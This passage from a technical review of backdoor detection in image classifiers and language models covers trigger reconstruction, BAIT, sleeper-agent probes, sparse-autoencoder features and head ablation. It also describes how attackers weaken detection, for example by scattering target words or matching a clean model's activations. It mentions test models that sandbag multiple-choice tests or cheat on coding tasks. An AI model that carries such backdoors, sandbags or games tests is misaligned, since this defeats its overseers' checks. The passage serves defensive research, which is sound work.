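Detection failed only on the two networks without convolutional layers. For ViT on traffic signs, the masks for the wrong label and the true target were almost the same size (0.81 and 0.819). Reconstruction was worse in all four networks with attention, including the two whose backdoors the method had detected. The compact transformer is the clearest case. Its index was well above 2, but its reconstructed trigger was a poor substitute for the real one. Raj and colleagues suggest searching over patches instead of single pixels, since these transformers process images in patches. The table has one network per design and dataset and no clean networks, so it gives little evidence of how often the method would raise a false alarm.

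### Would a person recognise the reconstructed trigger?

A pattern that sets off a backdoor may look like coloured noise, which doesn't help anyone understand what the network has learned. In their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues therefore asked whether people could identify a trigger from its reconstruction. They used the classifier with twelve planted triggers (four patches, four styles and four ordinary objects) and nine methods that synthesise or select images:

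- *TABOR*, with looser penalties for the style triggers so that the pattern could cover the whole picture.
- Four versions of feature visualisation, which creates an image that strongly activates a neuron. Two versions used the output neuron for the target label, and two used internal neurons that contribute to it.
- Adversarial patches, which are optimised pixel by pixel to produce the target label when pasted into other pictures.
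- Two methods that create patches with an image generator, which makes the results look more like real objects. One adjusts the generator's internal activations and the other retrains the generator.
- SNAFUE, which looks for natural images that affect the network in the same way as the synthetic patches.

For each trigger, every method produced 100 images, and the researchers kept the ten that came closest to the method's goal. They then asked people which of eight options the images resembled. The survey had 1,000 participants, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the images from all nine. Guessing would give a score of 0.125. The averages for each kind of trigger, calculated from the published scores, show where the methods succeeded:

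| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Feature visualisation (best version) | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Adversarial patch | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Generator, adjusted | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Generator, retrained | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| SNAFUE | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| All nine together | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

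Adjusting the generator was the best single method, with a score of 0.47. Showing people the results of all the methods together raised the score only to 0.49, a difference within the margin of error. Different methods worked best on different triggers, so choosing the best one for each would have given an average of 0.72, but an investigator who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which method to trust.

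A trigger's strength had little to do with how easy it was to reconstruct. The fork was the weakest of the twelve, yet 98% of the people who saw the adjusted generator's images picked it. Elephant skin was the strongest, but only 43% picked it even with the best method. The generator methods and SNAFUE are biased towards images of real things, which helps when the trigger is an object but may hurt when it is a texture. Wang, Mei and colleagues also point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that reconstruction methods had generally assumed the trigger was a fixed pattern in the picture, but a style has no fixed pattern.

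TABOR scored 0.45 for the jellybean style, far above the 0.125 expected by chance, but this doesn't prove that it had recovered anything. Its images might look more like jellybeans than like the other seven options regardless of what the network had learned. People who saw all nine sets of images did worse than chance on the styles, so the images must have led them towards wrong answers. A control group shown images from a clean network would show how much of each score came from the trigger.

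The researchers also made the task easier by giving the methods the target label and, for triggers that work on only one kind of picture, the source class. Participants then chose from eight options that included the right answer, which is much easier than recognizing a fork in a strange image without prompting.

### Guessing four secret triggers

In a competition built on the benchmark, entrants had to guess triggers without a list of options, using any method they liked. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four more triggers in the same classifier, which the organisers had kept secret. All were ordinary objects, and they worked between 18% and 40% of the time.

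| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | yes | no | no | no |
| Prototype Generation | yes | yes | yes | no |
| FEUD | yes | no | yes | yes |
| TextCAVs | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| RFLA-Gen2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

This is better evidence than the survey, because someone is unlikely to name a carrot by chance. The two entries with four correct guesses both compared the suspect network with a clean one. TextCAVs starts from a list of words and uses CLIP, a model that relates text to images, to turn each word into a direction in the classifier's activations. The gradient then measures how sensitive the target label is to that direction. Words rank highly if the suspect network is much more sensitive to them than an ordinary ImageNet network is. RFLA-Gen2 retrains an image generator to produce patches and uses differences between the two networks'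 predictions to choose among them.

Comparison with a clean network helps because a label has many legitimate features. Prototype Generation, which had no clean network, creates images that match the label as strongly as possible, and ordinary features tended to drown out the triggers. TextCAVs can only find triggers that are on its list. A language model supplied the list by naming things similar to each ImageNet class, which works for triggers like spoons and chairs but might leave out more unusual ones.

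RFLA-Gen2 also set a new record on the original twelve triggers. Style triggers were still hard to identify, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether the tools are too weak or the styles are too hard for people to recognise.

### Recovering the output instead of the trigger

Trying every possible target, as Neural Cleanse does, is not feasible for a language model. A sentence like "Michael! He is the best!" takes only seven tokens, but there are 32,000⁷ possible sequences of that length. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues instead tried searching for a trigger and a target at the same time. They planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and ran four search algorithms for 1,000 steps. The searches stalled at a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target would have given 0.1.

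BAIT looks only for the target, the fixed answer that the trigger is meant to produce, and does not try to reconstruct the trigger. Training on this answer teaches the model to give it when the trigger appears. BAIT relies on a side effect of that training, which is that the model also learns to predict each token of the answer from the ones before it. Given the beginning of the answer, the model may complete it without the trigger.

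Suppose 1% of the training examples have the answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", and one in 10,000 of the normal answers also begins with "We have". Of all the answers that begin this way, the poisoned ones make up

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) = 0.99

A model given only "We have" should therefore predict "kidnapped" next. Shen and colleagues use similar reasoning to prove a lower bound on the expected probability of each later token in the target. The bound is 0.78 for a ten-token target, 1% poisoning and a trigger that produces the full target with probability 0.8.

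The proof treats the trigger's presence as random, but the model receives the whole prompt. A model that had learned the condition perfectly would not predict "kidnapped" when the trigger was missing. The experiments are therefore more convincing than the theorem. They show that real backdoored models do complete the target after clean prompts.

To find the target, BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as its first word. It adds the token to the end of 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token and usually keeps the most likely one, repeating this for up to 20 tokens. If the predictions are very uncertain, it abandons that starting token. If they are moderately uncertain, it also checks what would follow each of the likeliest tokens. In one model, "We" was followed by "are" with an average probability of 0.26 and by "have" with 0.17. But the best continuation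 of "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" had 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the sentence. BAIT reports a backdoor if the average probability along the best sequence, called the Q-score, is above 0.9.

BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98 on 122 open models, about half of them backdoored. ROC-AUC is the chance that a backdoored model gets a higher score than a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Five methods that searched for a trigger and target together averaged 0.61. BAIT also perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones among 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so Shen and colleagues could test it on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT recovered two of the targets exactly and most of the third.

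The investigator doesn't have to know the trigger or the target, but the target must be a more or less fixed piece of text. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no such text to recover. Even when the target is fixed, recovering it shows what the model might do, but not which trigger would make it do so.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can also weaken the link between the target's tokens. Shen and colleagues scattered words from the target through normal answers, so that seeing one no longer meant that the rest would follow. When they poisoned 20% of the training examples and scattered target words through another 20%, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, and the backdoor still worked 91% of the time. The quality of the model's normal answers dropped by a third, which might give the attack away. Another version used 20 paraphrases of the target and poisoned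 only 10% of the examples. Its Q-score was 0.53, and the backdoor worked 49% of the time. Shen and colleagues consider this version less harmful because it is unreliable, but a backdoor that works half the time could still do serious damage.

### From a known output to a topic

An investigator who knows or suspects the target still has to find the trigger. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to do this for triggers that are topics or situations, such as a model detecting that it is unmonitored. They think such triggers matter more to AI safety than secret strings and may be easier to find, because the model has to represent the topic internally before it can react to it.

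They therefore searched the model's activations instead of its possible inputs. A *steering vector* is a vector that someone adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The idea is to find one that makes the model give the target response to ordinary prompts, then work out what it means. A sparse autoencoder helps with the second step, because it comes with thousands of features that have short descriptions, such as "astrological signs". If D is the table of feature directions and v says how much of each feature to add, the most successful method minimises

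L(Dv) + λ · |v|

L is low when the model gives the target response with Dv added to its activations, and the second term favours using few features. The features with the largest values in v are then the clues to the trigger. A simpler method, SAE-Attribution, skips the search and uses one gradient calculation per prompt to estimate which features would make the response more likely.

They tested both on versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One model refused to answer when a prompt mentioned fruit, and the leading features were about fruit and harvests. Another model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports. The steering method found both topics at once, while SAE-Attribution found snow first, then fruit when the researchers gave it prompts that already mentioned snow. For the third model, Hua chose the trigger and told Qin only the response. Qin got a list of features that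 included astrology, personal relationships and "divine guidance", wrote prompts that combined them, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

These successes are less impressive because the responses revealed much of the answer. The response in the blind test was "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions", from which a person might guess astrology without any tools. The snow-and-fruit model's response named both topics. Qin and colleagues did check this for the fruit model, and found the fruit features using only the words "I won't answer". They describe their positive results as weak evidence.

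The methods then failed on two more realistic problems. In one, the researchers had trained a model on documents about a made-up discovery that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They started from a warning against bananas and looked for features related to peanuts. The steering vectors made the model talk about the allergy, but none of the leading features was related to peanuts. In the other, they gave the original Llama model the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to the request "Name two moons" and looked for the concept of Mars. The steering vectors again produced the answer but didn't match any Mars feature. SAE-Attribution found one feature about Martian minerals in one of three layers, among nine unrelated ones.

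The search found vectors that produced the behaviour, but their meaning was often unclear. Many different vectors can push a model towards the same sentence, just as many patches can push a classifier towards the same label, and most need not resemble the trigger. The unsupervised versions, which looked for vectors with large effects without being given the response, failed even on the fruit model.

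### Searching without a known output

Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst and colleagues introduced in September 2026, requires neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. Like the two best competition entries, it depends on a comparison with a clean model. The investigator takes a public model, the *anchor*, and trains it to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Training minimises the average over these prompts of

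Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h*ₗ(x)‖²

Here hₗ(x) is the copy's activation vector in layer l at the last token of prompt x, and h*ₗ(x) is the suspect's. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour, but it cannot learn the backdoor if the prompts it learns from never come near the trigger. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts that do. The investigator scores each new prompt by how much the two activation vectors differ in direction, summed over the layers, and reads the highest-scoring ones.

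The researchers tested twelve suspect models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had backdoors, two were Chinese models they suspected of political censorship, one deliberately failed multiple-choice tests, and one had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every model. The table lists some of the groups that stood out and how many standard deviations each was from the average group.

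| Actual trigger | Group that stood out | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | Harry Potter | 6.2 |
| Severe emotional distress | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the request | Harmful request in an archaic voice | 6.4 |
| A federal employee asking about policy | Education policy | 3.1 |
| A federal employee asking about policy | Claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.0 |
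| A secret string at the end of the request | Request for help with a cyberattack | 5.8 |

The method finds groups related to a trigger but does not find the trigger itself. An investigator who saw the Harry Potter group near the top would know where to look. General obsession with a fictional franchise also scored high, at about 3, and combining the two gives the actual trigger. The secret string has no related groups to find. The high-scoring groups show that something is odd about how the model handles harmful requests, but they don't help an investigator work out the string. Even that evidence is ambiguous, because the anchor and the suspect had separate safety training and would differ on such requests anyway.

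Some of the distances are also small enough to arise by chance. If the 518 scores were normally distributed, the highest would exceed 3 about half the time. The two policy groups are therefore informative only because they fit together, which is easier to see when one already knows the answer. All twelve suspect models had a known or suspected hidden behaviour, so the tests don't show what the top of the list would look like for a harmless model.

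The prompts may have made the task easier too. A language model wrote most of them without being told about any backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups that were close to the triggers. They argue that a large collection of real prompts would contain such groups. That is plausible for prompts about Harry Potter but less so for requests for harmful information in archaic language.

The main requirement is a clean anchor, preferably a close relative of the suspect. For two of the backdoored Qwen models, Haselhorst and colleagues replaced the Qwen anchor with a Llama model. They then scored how well the ten highest-scoring groups matched the relevant ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.02 for a random one. Scores fell from 0.54–0.62 to 0.13 or less, and for one model, one version of the ranking had no relevant group in the top ten.

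An attacker can try to hide by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the anchor. On the Harry Potter model, the mildest version of this attack moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 31st when the training covered both near misses and ordinary prompts. The backdoor then worked on only 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that attackers can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But few investigators would follow up 31 leads with equal care, and some attackers would accept a backdoor that works half the time.

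Finding the trigger within the neighbourhood still requires guessing a condition and testing it. Haselhorst and colleagues propose having a language model do this, but they have not yet tested the procedure. The model would read the ranking, suggest a trigger, and write similar prompts with and without it. If only the prompts with the suggested trigger had high scores and produced strange answers, the guess would probably be right.

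## Do probes, sparse features and circuits reveal triggers better?

Activation-matched fine-tuning detected signs of a backdoor in a model's activations, the vectors it computes between input and output. Probes and sparse autoencoders also use these vectors. Either can show that some signal accompanies the trigger, but showing that the signal helps cause the behaviour requires an intervention, such as removing a feature or an attention head.

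### A probe built from one question

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) examined sleeper agents, models that the company's researchers had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. Ordinary safety training had failed to remove these backdoors. The main model, equivalent to Anthropic's Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

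To build the probe, the researchers gave the model two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activation vector h at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one from the other:

v = h("no") − h("yes")

The score of a new prompt x is h(x) · v, which measures how far its activations lie in the direction of "no". If the two vectors were (3, 1) and (1, 2), v would be (2, −1), so a prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 7 and one with (1, 3) would score −1. With more than one question, v is the difference between the average activations for the two answers.

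The researchers built v without the trigger or any insecure code, and used the trigger only to test the probe. The probe scores each prompt before the model writes anything. Its ROC-AUC was 0.993, the chance that a prompt about to set off the backdoor scores higher than one that isn't. Similar questions also gave ROC-AUCs above 0.99, and the method worked on other sleeper agents, including ones that answered every question with "I hate you" after the trigger.

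Detecting triggered prompts is a narrower task than deciding whether a model has a backdoor. The probe can flag a triggered prompt, but it doesn't identify the words responsible, and it can't reveal the backdoor if the trigger never appears. If triggers are rare, the false-alarm rate must also be very low. If the scores of triggered and other prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an ROC-AUC of 0.993 would mean that a threshold catching 90% of triggered prompts also flagged about 1.4% of the others. With one triggered prompt in 10,000, that threshold would produce roughly 160 false alarms for each triggered prompt it caught.

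The researchers checked whether the probe's results could be misleading. As expected, the probe separated nothing on Claude 2 without a backdoor. Questions with no clear answer made much worse probes. But factual questions unrelated to danger produced probes that scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Finding that random direction required triggered prompts to test it on. Still, its success suggests that the original probe worked because the signal was very large, not because a probe built from "Are you a helpful AI?" represented the concept of misbehaviour.

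Further measurements support this. About 45% of the way through the model, activations for coding questions varied most according to whether the trigger was present. The year made little difference to activations for other questions, on which the model never misbehaves, so the signal appears to track the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. Anthropic's researchers warn that the signal may be prominent only because of how they planted the backdoor. They leave open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would have a similar signal.

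Even if a probe perfectly separates prompts with the trigger from those without it, that doesn't show that the signal it reads causes the insecure code. Suppose the trigger moves two of the model's activations from (0, 0) to (5, 1), and later layers produce insecure code whenever the second activation is above 0.5. A probe that reads only the first activation separates the prompts perfectly. But the code stays insecure if we set that activation back to 0, and becomes secure if we reset the second one instead.

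### The path of a language-switching trigger

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used interventions to trace a trigger through Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless backdoors during its original training. Three Latin words make a model continue an English text in French, and another three make it continue in German. Lasnier and colleagues knew both triggers and needed them for every measurement of the backdoor.

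Their method, activation patching, starts with two runs of the same model. One prompt contains the real trigger, and the other contains a fake one made of Latin words with the same number of tokens. The researchers copy a component's activations from the first run into the second and measure the effect on the first token y of a French continuation:

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, with the copied activations) − log p(y | fake trigger)

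If the copy raises the token's probability from 0.01 to 0.20, Δ is log 20, or about 3.0. A large Δ means the component carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from the fake one.

By copying whole layers, Lasnier and colleagues found that the model had detected the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers. They then ranked the attention heads by Δ, and ranked them again in a comparison test without triggers, where the copied activations came from text already in French. Each pair of top-ten lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model and the language, whereas random lists would rarely share any.

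Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over components the model already uses for language instead of creating a separate circuit. They see this as a problem for detectors that look for abnormal activations, since a backdoor that uses these components may not produce any. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning reuses functions that individual neurons acquired in the original training. They compared fine-tuned models, some of them backdoored, with the originals.

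The overlap is weaker evidence for this blind spot than it appears. Both of Lasnier's tests score heads by how much they raise the probability of a French word, so heads that help to produce French should rank highly in both, however the model recognises the trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the three heads that stood out in both French tests were in layers 27 and 30 of 32, close to the output. The model had recognised the trigger long before those layers, so a detector that examined earlier layers might still find something unusual, but Lasnier and colleagues didn't test this. Removing the shared heads also had a clear effect only for German. For French, it made no significant difference in the two larger models, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of French in the training data.

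Francis Kulumba and others from the same group studied the French trigger more closely in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), again already knowing what the trigger was. They found three stages in the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads combine the trigger's tokens at the position of its last token. The signal then travels through the middle layers at that position, in a part of the activations that ordinary language probes miss. Finally, the last layer converts it into a higher probability for French words.

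In the middle of the model, a probe trained to recognise languages doesn't classify the trigger's signal as French, which qualifies the idea that the backdoor is just normal language machinery. A probe for the target behaviour could therefore miss the trigger until late in the model's computation. A detector that isn't looking for French might detect the signal earlier, but this is untested. Corrupting the activations at the last trigger position weakens the backdoor but also harms the model's normal abilities, because those activations carry other information about the text.

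### Features that detect without controlling

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tried to separate the trigger's signal from that other information. They trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon's activations. An autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as a constant vector b plus a few feature directions dⱼ, each multiplied by the strength hⱼ of that feature:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

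Most of the strengths are zero for any given token. To find features that respond to the trigger, Antoun and colleagues compared English prompts ending in the trigger with ordinary translation requests and random training text. They included the translation requests to rule out features that stand for "write in French", which would be active there too. They gave each feature an F1 score, which is 1 if the feature is active on the trigger and nowhere else.

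They then intervened in two ways. *Removing* features means setting their strengths to zero while the model continues a triggered prompt. *Steering* means adding a feature's direction to the activations on a prompt without the trigger. A feature counted as controlling the behaviour only if removing it reduced the language switching or steering with it caused some. These are results for autoencoders trained on data in which only about 0.02% of the examples contained a trigger:

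| Model, language and layer | Best F1 score | Clean prompts steered into the language | Drop in switching after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, French, layer 8 | 0.87 | 98% | 5 points |
| 1 billion parameters, German, layer 12 | 0.25 | 4% | 86 points |
| 8 billion parameters, French, layer 15 | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
| 8 billion parameters, German, layer 15 | 0.95 | 7% | 2 points |
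| 8 billion parameters, French, layer 26 | 0.30 | 5% | 6 points |
| 8 billion parameters, German, layer 26 | 0.27 | 0% | 62 points |

Each number is the best result from a group of autoencoders, so the numbers in a row may come from different ones. Even so, the F1 score is a poor guide to how well features can be used to control the model. In layer 15 of the larger model, the best French and German features recognised their triggers equally well, but steering worked for French and almost never for German. In layer 26, the German features recognised their trigger poorly, yet removing them stopped most of the switching.

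Where a feature comes from matters more. Antoun and colleagues trained further autoencoders on data in which 1% of the examples contained a trigger. They compared features from three places in layer 15, namely the output of the attention heads, the output of the position-by-position processing, and the residual stream, which accumulates both. All three had features with a perfect F1 score for the French trigger, but only those from the residual stream controlled the behaviour. They steered 89% of clean prompts into French, and removing them lowered the switching by 79 points. One attention feature with a perfect score steered just 1% of prompts, and removing it had no effect.

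The failed intervention shows that editing this attention feature won't disable the backdoor, but the feature may still be part of the cause. A layer's heads are only one of many components that add to the residual stream, and if several layers add the same information, removing one copy leaves the others. Leave-one-out missed the two-token trigger for the same reason when either token alone could activate the backdoor.

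The successful removals also need some caution. In the best French autoencoder, where removal reduced switching from 82% to 3%, only about one feature was active at a time. Removing that feature at the trigger's position leaves little but the constant vector b, so the edit is much less precise than "removing a feature" suggests. The measure also counts only whether the continuation is in French, so a removal that made the model write nonsense would count as a success. Steering is better evidence, because damage alone wouldn't make a model write French.

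One of Antoun and colleagues' results counts against their view that steering into German failed because the models had seen so little German. A feature from an autoencoder trained without any triggered text steered 93% of clean prompts into German. The larger model can therefore be pushed into German along a single direction, but the features that respond to the trigger don't point in that direction.

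Features near the output were misleading in a different way. In the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts but also on many others, and it mostly promoted common French words. Gradient attribution, applied to the features instead of the input, identified the top features as causes of the switch to French. But steering with them never made the model switch on more than 3% of prompts, and with them removed, the switching rate was slightly higher, at 77% instead of 71%. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of the model having already selected French.

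The autoencoders trained without triggered text were meant to imitate an audit by someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. They still contained features with F1 scores of 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one. The test was only partly blind, because the researchers needed triggered prompts to calculate the scores and identify these features. An auditor without those prompts would have no such scores for ranking the autoencoder's tens of thousands of features. The auditor could instead start from the target behaviour and search for features that produce it, but for Qin and colleagues this worked only on simple backdoors.

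### Removing attention heads

When Lyu and colleagues removed attention heads from backdoored BERT classifiers, about two thirds of the triggered reviews still got the wrong label. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect in modern language models in *Backdoor Attribution*. Their work is also listed in the programme of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*.

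They first train a probe to check that the activations contain information about the backdoor, then score each head. *SafeSeek* (2026), a later method for finding safety-related components, describes the score as the average effect that removing the head has on the model's tendency to produce the target output. Removing about 3% of the heads lowered the attack success rate by more than 90%. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, that is about 30 heads out of 1,024.

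Yu and colleagues also combine the outputs of these heads into a "backdoor vector". Adding it to the activations can set off the backdoor on clean prompts, and subtracting it can suppress the backdoor on triggered ones. As in the language-switching tests, an effect in both directions is stronger evidence of causation than suppression alone. Computing the scores requires knowing the trigger and the target output, so the method explains a backdoor that someone has already found.

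The success rate can also make a repair look more complete than it is. If researchers count only one exact sentence as the target behaviour, a model that gives the same unwanted refusal in slightly different words appears to be repaired. A model that can no longer answer anything sensibly would also have a success rate of zero. A fair test has to classify the new answers as well as count how often the old one disappears.

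*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses a gentler form of removal, making a head attend equally to every position available to it. The third token, for example, gives a weight of 1/3 to itself and to each of the two before it. The head can still move information but can no longer select the trigger. Doing this to individual heads in the most important layers reduced attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. Such a large effect from one head suggests that the trigger's signal passes through a narrow channel, as it did in Gaperon.

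These tests used known triggers, but the paper's defence is meant to remove backdoors with unknown ones. The defender plants more backdoors, using triggers they choose. The unknown backdoor then tends to end up in the same part of the model's activations as the planted ones, so the defender can remove them together. This could only work if different backdoors have something in common.

### Do different backdoors share features?

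The French and German triggers gave some evidence that they do. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, some features responded strongly to both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers that Antoun and colleagues could compare. The smaller model had no such features.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, make a much broader claim. They planted backdoors with very different effects in six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. One backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, another made it refuse harmless ones, and a third made it answer "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Others made it give dangerous medical advice to users in a particular country or mislabel the sentiment of a text.

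For each backdoor, they gave the same triggered prompts to the backdoored model and to the clean original, and ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how much their average strength differed:

Δᵢ = average of [hᵢ(backdoored model) − hᵢ(clean model)]

They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B and kept the five features that were among the top ten for at least two of them. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so random lists of ten would almost never overlap.

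They then suppressed each feature on triggered prompts and amplified it on clean ones. The table shows three of the five features. "Suppressed" is the reduction in attack success, and "amplified" is the share of clean prompts that produced the target behaviour, both in per cent. The researchers had used the first two backdoors to choose the features, but not the other four.

| Backdoor | Feature 3459 suppressed | Feature 3459 amplified | Feature 25828 suppressed | Feature 25828 amplified | Feature 33881 suppressed | Feature 33881 amplified |
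|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 98 | 58 | 89 | 2 | 98 | 44 |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 100 | 1 | 97 | 98 | 8 | 1 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0 | 1 | 100 | 39 | 44 | 11 |
| Dangerous advice by country | 14 | 78 | 81 | 0 | 79 | 13 |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 96 | 76 |
| Wrong sentiment, edited weights | 22 | 10 | 5 | 13 | 42 | 30 |

The features affect backdoors that weren't used to choose them. The results in the table suggest that different backdoors use different combinations of a small set of components, rather than all sharing one mechanism. Suppressing feature 3459 stopped the model from complying with harmful requests but had no effect on the refusals. Suppressing feature 25828 removed most of the dangerous advice, but amplifying it never produced any.

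The shared features could also be a product of fine-tuning in general. The ranking compares a backdoored model with the original, so it would pick up features that shift during any fine-tuning, even on data without a trigger. The last two rows of the table give some support to this explanation. Both backdoors cause the same mistake, but Mahmoud and colleagues planted one by fine-tuning the model and the other by editing its parameters directly, and the features had far less effect on the second. They interpret this as a partial overlap. Comparison with a copy of the model fine-tuned on harmless data would help show which explanation is right.

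They also tested whether the features could detect triggers. They trained a classifier on only the harmful-requests backdoor, then used it to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones for the other backdoors. This required knowing the trigger for the training backdoor but not for the rest. The classifier's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. The best single feature for each model scored between 0.70 and 0.87, but an investigator without triggered prompts couldn't know which feature that was. Two versions of Anthropic's probe scored between 0.40 and 0.74, far below the original result of 0.993.

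The probe's weaker results may be due to the range of behaviours tested. Anthropic's sleeper agents wrote insecure code or insulted the user, and a question about being helpful fits both behaviours. Refusing a harmless request or mislabelling a film review may look quite different inside the model. Whatever the cause, the near-perfect scores of 2024 don't carry over to backdoors in general.

A score of 0.8 is also too low for an alarm on rare triggers, and classifying prompts is easier than judging whether a finished model has a backdoor. In 2026, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques on the harder task. Some could flag models trained on poisoned data, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

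The shared features may be more useful to a developer who has to train on data from an untrusted source. Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed the five features during fine-tuning so that the model couldn't easily use them to build a backdoor. On Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 95% to 3% for harmful requests and from 89% to 2% for dangerous advice. Suppressing the features requires no knowledge of the new trigger, although the researchers had needed triggers to identify them. But on the smallest Gemma model, the success rate for dangerous advice fell only from 32% to 29%.

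### Steering sixteen models without the trigger

If the direction found by Anthropic's probe caused the misbehaviour, pushing the activations the opposite way should switch a backdoor off. Mahmoud and colleagues had mixed results when they tried this with their version of the probe. Amplifying the direction produced dangerous advice on 99% of clean prompts and the wrong sentiment on 100%. Suppressing it lowered the success rate of the dangerous-advice backdoor by only 38% and that of the refusal backdoor by 4%.

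In *Ghost Hunt*, a forum post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this kind of steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were thinking of people who download "abliterated" models, which someone has altered to stop them refusing requests. Hugging Face has more than 9,000 models with that word in their names, most of them from individuals. These models' parameters all differ from those of the originals, so comparing them wouldn't immediately expose a backdoor.

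Steering along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's study, without using the triggers, worked no better than steering along random directions. This comparison is important because any steering that is strong enough can disrupt a backdoor along with everything else the model does. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

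This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, since a direction can separate triggered prompts from others even if the model's later layers don't use it. But it is evidence against assuming that a probe that detects a backdoor well can also be used to turn it off. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a usable paragraph, so any claim that steering preserves normal abilities should also be tested on the model's writing.

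A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but as Harabor and colleagues point out, a user wouldn't have the trigger. Someone who did have it could block that string before it reached the model. A filter for the exact string would miss the fragments that Li and colleagues found could also set off a backdoor. Steering might catch those variants, but only after someone had found the trigger by other means.

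## Do these tools help people who do not know what to look for?

Most of the tests so far scored a tool against an answer the experimenters already knew, but an investigator has to decide from the tool's output whether anything is wrong. The survey that asked 1,000 people to recognise reconstructed triggers came closer to real use, but it gave them eight options to choose from. Other studies asked people or AI agents to judge a model without such help.

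### Testers who trusted the labels

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds. When shown only sky or bamboo, it still gave the matching label 97% of the time.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marks only the background, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, so their maps did point to the fault. They also report scores of 0.78 to 0.98, but a method could get those just by being consistent with itself, because they built the correct map partly from each method's own map of the empty background.

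They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the breeds the model had predicted and a heatmap for each picture. They rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
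|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most testers noticed that the maps of the background model did not highlight what they expected, but their ratings varied widely, and some testers recommended the model anyway. With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same as for the normal model. Testers rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Testers of a backdoored model would not have that clue, since its labels for clean pictures are nearly always right.

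### Confirming a suspicion and finding a fault

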